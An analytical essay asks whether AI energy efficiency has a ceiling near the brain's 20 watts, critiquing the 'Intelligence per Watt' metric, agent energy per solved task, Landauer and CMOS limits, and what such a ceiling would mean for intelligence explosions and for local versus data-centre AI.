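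Memory is harder to get around. Training a model with 10 billion parameters in the usual way takes about 160 gigabytes for the parameters and related data, several times what a gaming GPU holds. Participants in large pooled runs have therefore mostly used professional servers. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of that size, in 2024 on up to 14 machines across three continents, each with eight H100 GPUs. Pooling like this removes the need for one large data centre, but an ordinary laptop cannot contribute much.

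Pooled runs have grown quickly. In March 2026, Covenant AI reported that it had trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only a fortieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. The run also used about 24 times what Byrnes thinks a human-level system would need. If he is right about hardware, groups outside the leading laboratories already have enough to build such a system and lack only the method.

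Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the compute used in the largest pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. It estimated that the pooled runs still used around 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. If both growth rates continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five years. That assumption is generous, because the early runs were so small that a few extra servers could multiply their size. To keep growing 20-fold a year, organisers would soon need to attract tens of thousands of chips whose owners could earn money by renting them to AI companies.

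Pooled hardware may be better suited to experiments than to training one large model. Karpathy wants many agents to run autoresearch on separate machines and share what they find, as a research community does. The machines would need to exchange only code and results, which a home connection can easily carry. But each experiment would have to fit on one participant's machine, so the agents could easily miss discoveries that help only large models.

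## What intelligence per watt measures

The argument that an efficiency ceiling would decentralise AI needs a measure of how much useful work an AI system gets from its electricity. Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI proposed one in November 2025 in *Intelligence per Watt*, a paper with the same title as the investor's blog post. They wanted to know how many of the questions people now send to data centres could be answered by a personal computer instead.

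They define intelligence per watt (IPW) as

mean accuracy ÷ mean power draw in watts

A model that answers 70% of questions correctly on a chip drawing 100 watts has an intelligence per watt (IPW) of 0.7 ÷ 100 = 0.007. IPW is a sensible measure for phones and laptops, which overheat if they draw too much power, but it is a poor basis for a ceiling on intelligence because it ignores how long the machine takes to answer.

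### The Stanford results

Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected about a million questions that each needed a single reply. Roughly half were real ChatGPT prompts and half were reasoning problems. They added 38,500 multiple-choice questions from two academic tests. They then gave the questions, one at a time, to more than 20 open-weight models running on eight kinds of chip.

In the study, a model counted as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters for each token. That includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token. It ran on an Apple desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than most people's computers have.

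The table shows the best local model and chip of each year. The last row divides accuracy by IPW to recover the power draw.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Questions answered correctly | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| IPW | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |
| Implied power | about 290 W | about 270 W | about 170 W |

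IPW rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips, which match the rise in accuracy and the fall in power shown in the table. Accuracy cannot triple again because it is already 71.3%. Reaching 100% would raise IPW by a factor of only 1.4, and any further gain on these questions would have to come from lower power. IPW could therefore level off because the test had become too easy, even if the technology were still improving quickly.

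Chips appear much more important when the same researchers divide accuracy by energy instead of power, because energy also depends on running time and newer chips finish sooner. On that measure, efficiency rose 18-fold in the 16 months to August 2025, with a factor of 3.0 from models and 5.9 from chips.

### What counted as a correct answer

The study's best-known result is that local models can answer 88.7% of the questions. This is a generous measure, because it counts a question as answered if at least one of the local models got it right. If 20 models guessed independently at random on a multiple-choice test with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models know far more than random guessers and share many of the same mistakes, but pooling their answers still inflates the result. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, the best single local model scored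 51.5%, while at least one local model was right on 83.6% of the questions.

To benefit from the pool, a user would have to know which model to trust on each question. In a review of *Intelligence per Watt*, researchers at the chip company Graphcore call this an unsolved engineering problem. They also object that the study compared the best of 20 local models with the best of only a few cloud models. The 71.3% figure for one model is a better guide to what a person could expect at home.

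Most chat prompts have no single correct answer. For these, Saad-Falcon and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and counted a win or a tie as correct. Their online summary of *Intelligence per Watt* instead names GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the models to match, which would be a harder test. Qwen3-235B scored 70.0% on the reasoning problems, against 82.9% for GPT-5, so a local model that ties with Qwen3-235B may still be well behind frontier models.

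Local models did worse on reasoning problems, which had reference answers. The best one scored 64.9%, compared with 88.9% on chat. In architecture and engineering, about 59% of the reasoning problems went unsolved by every local model. Progress was slowest on the hardest problems, which made up 16.5% of a smaller reasoning set. The success rate on these rose only from 3.3% in 2023 to 4.7% in 2025. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had selected them because current models failed on them, so a low score was almost guaranteed. Even so, nearly all of the measured improvement came from easier questions.

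They also simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million questions, with four small models on Apple chips and Qwen3-235B in a data centre. If the system always chose the smallest model that could answer correctly, it would use 80.4% less energy than Qwen3-235B alone. If it chose correctly 80% of the time, it would use 64.3% less.

The lower figure is the higher one multiplied by 0.8. This assumes that the large model answers whenever the system chooses wrongly, that failed local attempts use no energy, and that no wrong answer reaches the user. In practice, the system would often have to recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also say that the savings come mainly from using smaller models, which a data centre could run too. The simulation is therefore much better evidence for using small models than for using local hardware.

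### Why joules are a better basis for a ceiling

Suppose two devices answer the same questions equally well, but one draws less power and takes much longer.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Power | 10 W | 100 W |
| Time per question | 100 seconds | 2 seconds |
| IPW | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Energy per question | 1,000 J | 200 J |
| Energy per correct answer | about 1,430 J | about 286 J |

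Device A has ten times the IPW of device B but uses five times as much energy for each correct answer. Ten copies of device A draw as much power as one device B but produce a fifth as many correct answers.

IPW also depends on how many computers are used and how fast they run, even if the technology stays the same. Two identical computers answer twice as many questions as one in the same time, with the same accuracy, but they draw twice the power, so their IPW is half as high. If a computer runs at half the speed and draws half the power, its IPW doubles, although each answer takes as much energy as before. An engineer could keep raising IPW this way as long as power kept falling with speed.

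IPW in the Stanford sense therefore has no clear physical ceiling. The Landauer limit, for example, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, however long the erasure takes. A ceiling makes more sense if "intelligence per watt" means tasks solved per joule, which is the same as tasks solved per second per watt. Comparing a machine with a 20-watt brain would then also require knowing how long a person takes to do the same task.

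The difference matters for real devices. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small Qwen model on an iPhone 16 Pro, which drew 9.5 watts, took about 37 seconds per question and got 38.0% right. On an Nvidia workstation card, the same model drew 220 watts, took 2.5 seconds and got 44.5% right. These figures give the phone about 20 times the card's IPW, but it uses only about a quarter less energy per correct answer. The paper reports a sevenfold IPW advantage for the phone, which does not match its own accuracy and power figures.

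Energy per correct answer can also show whether compressing a model is worthwhile. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues stored the parameters of Qwen3-14B in 4 bits instead of 16, the model's energy use fell by a factor of 3.2 and its score on SuperGPQA fell from 54.5% to 49.0%. Because the model made more mistakes, its energy use per correct answer fell by a smaller factor, about 2.9.

### Local chips against data-centre chips

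Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that data-centre chips are at least 1.4 times as efficient as local chips running the same model. For Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, Nvidia's B200 had 1.4 times the IPW of Apple's M4 Max. Per joule, the B200 did 1.6 to 2.3 times as well as the M4 Max across the models they compared, and another data-centre chip, the SambaNova SN40L, did up to 7.4 times as well.

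The power readings for the Mac look much too high. Dividing accuracy by IPW gives about 350 watts for the Mac on these Qwen models, compared with about 250 watts for the B200. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists a maximum of 145 watts at the wall socket for a Mac Studio with an M4 Max. The study's Mac had more memory than the one Apple measured, so it may have drawn somewhat more, but Apple's maximum is 270 watts even for a Mac Studio with the much larger M3 Ultra chip. Saad-Falcon and colleagues put the error in software power readings at 10% to 15%, which is far too little to explain the difference.

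If the Mac really drew 145 watts, its IPW would be about 1.7 times the B200's, and its energy per correct answer with Qwen3-8B would be about the same. The study therefore does not clearly establish that the data-centre chip is more efficient when each machine handles one question at a time.

Data centres have a much larger advantage when they handle many questions together, which is called batching. A chip handling one question has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token it produces. If it handles 64 questions together, it can use the same reading to produce a token for each of them.

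A B200 running Qwen3-8B drew 255 watts when answering one question at a time and 883 watts when answering 64 at once. Energy per question fell from 6,449 joules to 548. By these figures, the chip took about 25 seconds to answer one question and about 40 seconds to answer 64. IPW calculated from the chip's total power would be 3.5 times lower with batching, even though each answer took almost 12 times less energy. For GPT-OSS-120B, batching cut the energy per answer nearly 20-fold.

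By a rough estimate, the Mac would use about 6,200 joules at 145 watts to answer a question with Qwen3-8B, 11 times as much as the B200 with batching. The B200 figure leaves out the rest of the data centre. According to *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), Google reports that a median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours across the whole serving system, but 0.10 in the active chips alone. With a similar overhead, the B200 would use about 1,300 joules per question, and the Mac would still use almost five times as much. Sending the data over a network adds little energy. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) estimates that transmission accounts for less than 0.25% of the energy when AI agents pass work between devices and data centres.

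Batching helps a company with millions of customers, which can fill its batches all day, but not a person who asks one question at a time. The owner of a home computer could get part of this advantage by running many agents at once, if the machine has enough memory and there is enough useful work for them.

### Agents and failed attempts

An agent may call a model dozens of times and start again when something goes wrong, so the energy for one reply is a poor guide to the energy for a finished task. Panigrahy and colleagues instead calculate

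energy per solved task = energy of all attempts, including failures ÷ number of tasks solved

In one test, an agent running on the model Mistral 7B failed twice at a reasoning problem and finished it on the third attempt. The attempts used 160, 167 and 159 joules, about 487 in all. Counting only the last attempt would miss two thirds of the energy. The agent made 21 model calls, so it used about 23 joules per call, and that figure would have been almost the same if the agent had finished on its first attempt.

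Dividing energy by the number of tasks a model solved, rather than the number it was given, can change which model looks best. Panigrahy and colleagues ranked models both ways, and the winner changed in 6 of 14 rankings. In all six, TinyLlama, a very small model, used the least energy per task it was given, but a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model used less per solved task because it was right much more often.

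Agents also use energy on planning and checking that easy tasks do not need. The Qwen model answered a school mathematics problem correctly in a single call, using 142 joules. As an agent, it planned, solved the problem twice and wrote a final answer, using 853 joules to reach the same result. Across 41 comparisons on questions that a single call often got right, agents used 1.8 to 51 times as much energy per solved task. Agents did better on an exact calculation because they could use a calculator and the single call could not.

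An agent that uses ten times as much energy as a single call can achieve more per unit of energy only if the single call fails more than 90% of the time. Many of the most valuable tasks easily meet that condition. For example, no single reply can complete a long software project. Panigrahy and colleagues mostly tested small models on short problems, and their agents did not check their answers before finishing. The ratios may therefore be very different for the strongest coding agents.

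Saad-Falcon and colleagues added a small test of agents to a revised version of their paper. In one part, an agent attempted 80 tasks by typing commands into a computer. Using the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5, a Mac solved 37.5% of them, and a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips solved 39.7%. The Mac's IPW was 3.7 times higher, but it used about 17,500 joules per solved task compared with the server's 5,800, the same reversal as with devices A and B. The Mac's power reading is again above Apple's maximum, but even at 145 watts it would have used about 8,600 joules per solved task. The server was also working on one task at a time, without the benefit of batching.

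*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) measured local agents on engineering tasks and found that the success rate matters more than the energy of a single run. *AgentStop* (2026) reduces the energy wasted on failures by predicting which runs on a consumer device will fail and stopping them early. Both results suggest that a small model can use a lot of energy per completed task when the work is difficult, even if it draws little power.

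### Hard tasks and the energy of training

Energy per solved task still depends on the choice of tasks. A computer that can write an email with 500 joules may be unable to design a chip, however much energy it uses. The main study in *Intelligence per Watt* left out work such as using tools, planning over many steps and reading long documents. The paper's summary notes that local models trail frontier models by up to 45 percentage points on such work. To test for a brain-equivalent, researchers would need to measure energy on tasks that take people hours or weeks, and count only the systems that can do them reliably.

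IPW and energy per solved task also leave out the energy used in training. Suppose a training run uses 10 gigawatt-hours. Spread over ten billion answers, that adds 3,600 joules to each, but over a trillion answers it adds only 36. Training therefore adds the most energy per answer for models that few people use or that developers replace quickly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list distillation among the reasons local models have improved, so a local model's answers may also depend on energy used to train a much larger model in a data centre.

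## Whether there is a ceiling near the brain's 20 watts

The number of tasks a system can solve per joule depends on both its hardware and its algorithm:

tasks per joule = operations per joule ÷ operations per task

Intelligence per watt could be limited in three ways. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Practical chips need far more energy than that, so engineers may run out of improvements long before they reach the physical minimum. Every task also takes some minimum number of operations, even with the best possible algorithm. People who say the brain is close to the limit usually mean the limit for practical hardware. That limit alone would not cap intelligence per watt, because a better algorithm could solve the same task with fewer operations.

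### What the 20 watts pay for

An adult brain uses about 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute, a fifth of what the body uses at rest, according to *Synapses*, an article on the brain's energy use. Cells get about 20 joules from food for each millilitre of oxygen, so the brain draws about 16 watts. The 20-watt figure is a round number, and some writers use a lower one. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses 12 watts, and Cannell uses 10. A factor of two matters little here, because estimates of how much the brain computes differ by factors of thousands.

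Computation uses little of the brain's 20 watts. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separate the energy used to process signals from the energy used to send them. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimates that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. A machine that did only this work, at the same efficiency, would need less than 4 watts. But other parts of the brain also do useful work, and living cells need energy to maintain themselves.

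The 20 watts also leave out the rest of the body. A resting person uses about 80 watts in total, and a fair comparison between an AI system and a worker, rather than a brain, would use at least that figure.

### The physical limit, and the brain's distance from it

The Landauer limit for erasing one bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

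Forethought uses this to estimate the maximum FLOP per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. If each FLOP erases 10 bits, the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought put the chips of early 2025 at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

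The brain is harder to place on this scale because it does not work in FLOP. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how much arithmetic a computer would need to match it, given the right software. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough.

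Carlsmith also made an estimate based on vision. A program that classifies ten images a second about as well as people do needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. He multiplied this by 100 to allow for everything the program still gets wrong, and assumed that the brain uses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its capacity on the same task. The result is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, close to his other estimate, though he calls some of these inputs "very made-up".

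Dividing estimates of the brain's computing speed by 20 watts gives a central estimate of about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, with a range from 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵. The central estimate is five times Forethought's figure for chips. The physical limit is about 600,000 times higher than the central estimate and 6,000 times higher than even the top of the range.

Most other work also places the brain's energy use far above Landauer's limit. Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times as much energy per bit as the ideal. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), thought it very unlikely that the brain computes near Landauer's limit, and noted that biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

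By contrast, Ma and Guo, in *High-performance neuromorphic computing*, use their own theory of how the brain handles information to calculate an efficiency of up to 79% of the Landauer limit. *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*, from Neuroscience News, publicised the result. In their theory, the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 6,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. On Forethought's conversion, even that rate at 20 watts would be only 1% of the limit, so the 79% must depend on a very different way of counting erased bits. Because the figure is a prediction from a theory, it is weak evidence against the more direct estimates.

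If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the gap between brains and AI may have more to do with algorithms than with chips. One Nvidia H100 already matches that estimate, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, using 35 times the brain's power, but nobody knows how to make it do all of a person's intellectual work. Byrnes makes a similar comparison to argue that one gaming GPU could run a human-level system. But at the top of Carlsmith's range, the same work would take a hundred H100s and 70 kilowatts, so chips would also need to improve a lot.

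A computer also needs enough memory to hold the network it runs. Cannell estimates that a GPU from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory required.

### How far conventional chips can improve

Chips will stop becoming more energy-efficient well before the Landauer limit if engineers keep using CMOS, the present technology. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated this earlier limit by adding up the minimum energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. They also considered current that leaks through idle transistors and found it negligible.

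The energy used for switching is estimated as the energy per switch times the number of switches per operation. A switch has to hold its state reliably, which takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch at a time, and control circuits could raise that to 3,000. The energy used in the wires is estimated by multiplying their capacitance per centimetre (capacitance is the charge stored per volt), their length, the number of wires and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007, so most of the savings would have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages.

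They then drew random values from the plausible range for each quantity, many thousands of times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers. The energy needed for multiplication grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length, so the 16-bit equivalent is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. That is about 200 times better than the H100, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in each direction.

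| | FLOP per joule | Power for 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10¹² | about 700 W |
| Chips of early 2025 (Forethought) | 10¹³ | 100 W |
| Brain (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 5 × 10¹³ | 20 W |
| Limit for conventional chips, 16-bit numbers | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 W |
| Limit for conventional chips, 4-bit numbers | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 0.2 W |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00003 W |

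On these figures, conventional chips could become 6 to 90 times as efficient as the brain, depending on how precise their arithmetic must be. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second instead, the best conventional chip could only just equal it, even with 4-bit numbers. So a practical ceiling near 20 watts is possible only if the brain's requirement is towards the top of Carlsmith's range.

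The estimate may overstate how efficient chips can be, because it covers mainly the wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching numbers from memory can take far more energy than doing arithmetic on them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives an example in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) and fetching them takes about 64,000 times as much. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues leave out several technologies that could be more efficient, including optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory.

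At their usual pace, engineers will not reach the limit until about 2044. The energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years, so a 200-fold improvement from 2023, which requires between seven and eight doublings, would take about 21 years.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the practical limit

Cannell reaches a lower ceiling in *Brain Efficiency* by asking what it would cost to build the brain's own circuits as efficiently as possible.

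Cannell starts with the energy a switch needs to work reliably. A switch that uses only the Landauer minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts, is useless because thermal noise makes it fail about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it still fails about 1% of the time, and a reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt, or 50 times the minimum. The brain uses very low voltages and compensates for the noise by combining many charged particles. Cannell estimates that a synapse needs about 100,000 of them to multiply with 8-bit precision, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain.

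Cannell then applies the same minimum to wires. Each nanometre of an ordinary wire behaves like another switch, so moving a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules, close to what engineers measure in real chips. At an average of ten bits a second, all the brain's wiring would need about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts with less reliable signals. Levy and Calvert's estimate of 3.5 watts for long-distance communication is only a few times higher than the 1 watt figure, which supports Cannell's view that the brain wastes little energy on its wiring.

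The brain's greatest advantage over present chips is that it stores information where it uses it. In a GPU, the memory chips are about 3 centimetres from the processor. Reading the 10¹⁵ bits of a brain-sized network over that distance would take about 3,000 joules, and reading them 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A synapse both stores its connection strength and applies it, so only the neurons' signals have to travel. Batching would divide the 300 kilowatts among many copies of the network, but a copy running alone would use all of it.

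Cannell concludes that the brain is probably within a factor of ten or so of the practical limit for a device of its size. But his minimums for synapses and wires total 0.2 to 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts he attributes to the brain. He also accepts that a smaller device, with shorter wires, might be more efficient by a few orders of magnitude. He objects that it would overheat, calculating that a brain a tenth as wide, with the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. However, that calculation is for an object that loses heat only by radiation, whereas blood cools the brain and liquid can cool a chip. Shorter wires would also reduce the power. Cannell's argument therefore does not rule out a brain-equivalent that draws much less than 20 watts.

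### Limits of physics and limits of engineering

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the main reply to Cannell, accepts that ordinary chips have these costs but denies that physics requires them. A switch may need 1 electronvolt to hold a bit reliably, but a computer could in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A machine also doesn't have to multiply by combining noisy particles. By the reply's calculation, a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could take as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate for a synapse.

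Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either. The reply gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Superconducting wires, which conduct electricity without resistance, could give computers some of that advantage, but they would have to be very cold. Cannell had dismissed them as impractical for the foreseeable future.

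In the comments, Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, "the kind that humans know how to build now". When another commenter said that his usual wording was misleading, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". This does little to weaken his forecasts for the next decade or so. But the argument for decentralisation depends on a limit that further research cannot overcome, and Cannell does not claim to have found one.

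### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. If a computer adds 5 and 7 and keeps only the 12, it has lost information, because 12 could have come from many other pairs. If it also keeps the 5, it can recover the 7, so it has erased nothing. A reversible computer would do every step this way, copy out the final answer and then run backwards to clear its memory. Carlsmith notes that, in theory, such a machine could carry out arbitrarily complicated computations with very few erasures and a manageable increase in steps and memory.

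It is unclear whether a practical reversible computer can be built. Reversible circuits save energy by moving charge slowly, so that most of the energy returns to the power supply instead of turning into heat. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* casts doubt on whether they could work at the speeds processors need. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a post offering money for a careful review of Cannell's claims, lists sensitivity to noise and the energy needed to correct errors among the drawbacks. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, argued that other costs wipe out the savings and that physicists in his field regard the idea as a "non-starter".

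Cannell said in 2023 that almost nobody was working on reversible computing, so the lack of progress is only weak evidence that it can't work. Wolpert's view is still a reason not to count on it. Chips that compute inside their memory seem likely to arrive sooner. They would reduce what Cannell identifies as the largest source of waste in present hardware, and he expects engineers to copy the brain in this way once ordinary chips stop improving.

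### The fewest operations a task needs

Better hardware is only half of the formula, and the brain is a poor guide to the other half. For addition, the ceiling on tasks per joule is far above what the brain achieves. If a person takes five seconds to add two nine-digit numbers, the brain uses 100 joules. A chip can fetch the numbers and add them using about 1.3 billionths of a joule, nearly 80 billion times less.

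Writing is a fairer comparison than long addition, which the brain did not evolve to do. Google reports that a median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. If a person needed five minutes to write the same reply, their brain would use 6,000 joules, about seven times as much. The person's answer may be better, and Google's figure leaves out training energy. Still, even on today's inefficient chips, AI systems may already use less energy than a brain for some ordinary mental work.

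AI systems still can't do some other tasks however much power they use, so there is no energy use to compare with the brain's. A future algorithm might solve these tasks with more operations than the brain uses or with far fewer. Mathematicians can sometimes prove the minimum number of operations a task needs. For example, sorting 1,000 items by comparing them in pairs takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Nobody has such a proof for running a company or designing an experiment.

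Carlsmith explains this gap with the analogy of an old bridge. Someone who counts its bricks learns how many are enough to span the river, but not whether a better design would need fewer. Similarly, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second may be enough to match the brain, but the minimum could be much lower.

### What evolution is evidence of

The best argument for a ceiling near the brain is that evolution has had a very long time to find something better. The brain is 2% of the body's weight but uses a fifth of its energy at rest, and an animal that could think as well on less food would have an advantage. For this reason, Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain for energy efficiency. Cannell adds that primates, whales and elephants evolved large brains separately. Humans have about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex (the outer part of the brain involved in reasoning), and long-finned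 pilot whales have about 37 billion.

But all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor. Their similar brains suggest that evolution found good ways to arrange neurons, but are not evidence about materials it never tried. Evolution could not use metal wires or light, or start again from a clean design. Carlsmith lists other constraints that engineers do not share, including the size of the genome, the slowness of cells and the need to grow the brain inside a living body.

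Differences between people are also evidence against a ceiling on the brain's software. Two people whose brains use about the same power can differ enormously in how quickly they solve a mathematical problem, or in whether they solve it at all. Forethought takes this variation as a sign that brain algorithms have room to improve. Some of the variation comes from practice and education, which means that better training can also let a brain do much more per joule.

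Human-level thinking can therefore run on 20 watts, and evolution has probably come close to the best that neurons can do. This is much weaker evidence about the best that a machine can do. A bird may fly further than a jet on the same energy, as one of Cannell's commenters pointed out, but the jet is faster and carries more.

### What a ceiling would do to an intelligence explosion

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell disputes Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden leap in AI capability. He argues that if the brain's hardware and software are both efficient, there is "little to no room" for recursive self-improvement. The amount of room depends on how far below the ceiling AI would be when self-improvement began, and AI could also become more powerful in other ways.

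Cannell assumes that AI will match the brain's ability and its efficiency at about the same time. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* expects algorithms to match the brain's capability first. If the first AI system able to replace a human researcher drew 20 kilowatts, it could become 1,000 times more efficient before it reached 20 watts. That is about ten doublings, enough for a dramatic acceleration. Research agents now run on large servers, which suggests that AI will reach human ability before it reaches the brain's efficiency.

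His case for efficient software is also weaker than his case for efficient hardware. He calls it "softer and less quantitative" and bases it largely on having predicted that larger networks would keep improving. He estimates that a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in its first 30 years, and in 2023 he expected AGI to take about as much training compute as GPT-4. Developers have since trained larger models that still cannot do everything a person can. This suggests that the models' algorithms learn much less efficiently than the brain.

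Forethought's estimate that software could improve by 13 orders of magnitude includes the gap in learning efficiency between AI and the brain. In early 2025, Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, compared with 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning, so matching the brain would save five orders of magnitude. The other eight, for which it gives a range of 4 to 12, come from improving on the brain's data and algorithms. Those eight are mostly guesswork, but the first five alone would leave plenty of room for an explosion in learning efficiency, even if running a model took as much energy as before.

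A computer could also think faster without being more efficient. By Cannell's figures, a computer built like the brain would draw 10 watts at the brain's speed and 10 kilowatts at 1,000 times that speed. At the higher speed, it would use the same energy per thought but do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Research would speed up by less than 1,000 times, because experiments would still take time.

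Machines also have an advantage because a trained model can be copied, while each new person has to learn from scratch. A brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years. If a developer used 10 gigawatt-hours to train a model and then ran a million copies, each copy's share of the training energy would be 10 kilowatt-hours, about 500 times less. An AI system could therefore learn much less efficiently than a brain and still need far less training energy per copy.

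The total supply of energy is a distant limit. Giving every person on Earth a 20-watt brain-equivalent would take about 165 gigawatts, roughly 5% of the electricity the world now generates. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need more energy than civilisation can supply. It bases its comparison on Frontier, a supercomputer that draws 21 megawatts. Even at Frontier's efficiency, the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that Carlsmith estimates for the brain would take only about 12.5 kilowatts. The paper's conclusion holds only if superintelligence needs vastly more computation than a human brain does.

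Electricity is not yet the main cost of AI hardware. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 selling for $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a machine equivalent to the brain and running at the supposed ceiling would cost about $18 a year to power. One that was 1,000 times less efficient would cost about $17,500 a year, which is less than many salaries. Cannell accepts that energy will not hold back early AGI, though he expects it to become a larger share of the cost.

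A ceiling near the brain's efficiency would therefore change the later part of an intelligence explosion more than the beginning. Once efficiency stopped rising, doubling the number of brain-equivalents would take twice as many chips and twice as much electricity. Forethought estimates that chip production could eventually grow about 300,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, but this growth would require new factories and power stations at every step.

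## Whether a ceiling would shift power to local hardware

If the ceiling exists and a brain-equivalent draws 20 watts, power would disperse only if affordable devices came close to the ceiling and extra watts gave their owner little extra advantage. Ordinary devices may well come that close. The value of extra watts depends on the task. They add almost nothing to a well-written letter, but they could determine who is first to find a flaw in a bank's software.

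### Machines that are good enough

People who expect AI to disperse often compare it with the move from mainframes to personal computers. According to the Stanford summary of *Intelligence per Watt*, the amount of computing per watt doubled every 18 months between 1946 and 2009, which makes 42 doublings, or a factor of about four trillion. Personal computers won most of the mainframes' work by becoming good enough for what people wanted to do, on the power that a small machine could use, and did not have to overtake mainframes to do so.

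Most AI requests may be just as undemanding. The Stanford summary cites ChatGPT usage data in which 77% of requests are for practical guidance, information or help with writing. A home device that handled these well would cover most of what people now ask, but not necessarily the most valuable part, because the data count a request for a recipe the same as a request to redesign a chip.

Later events fit the prediction less well. The same efficiency gains made huge data centres possible, and much of the work that had moved to personal computers then moved to those data centres. The spread of personal computers also gave a few companies great power over buyers. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues treat American firms' dominance of operating systems, developer tools and AI chips as a national advantage, but people in other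 countries may see themselves as dependent on those firms.

The models that consumer hardware can run are not far behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that one top gaming GPU, Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch's data end in August 2025, so the lag may have changed since. It may also have been longer in practice than the benchmarks suggest.

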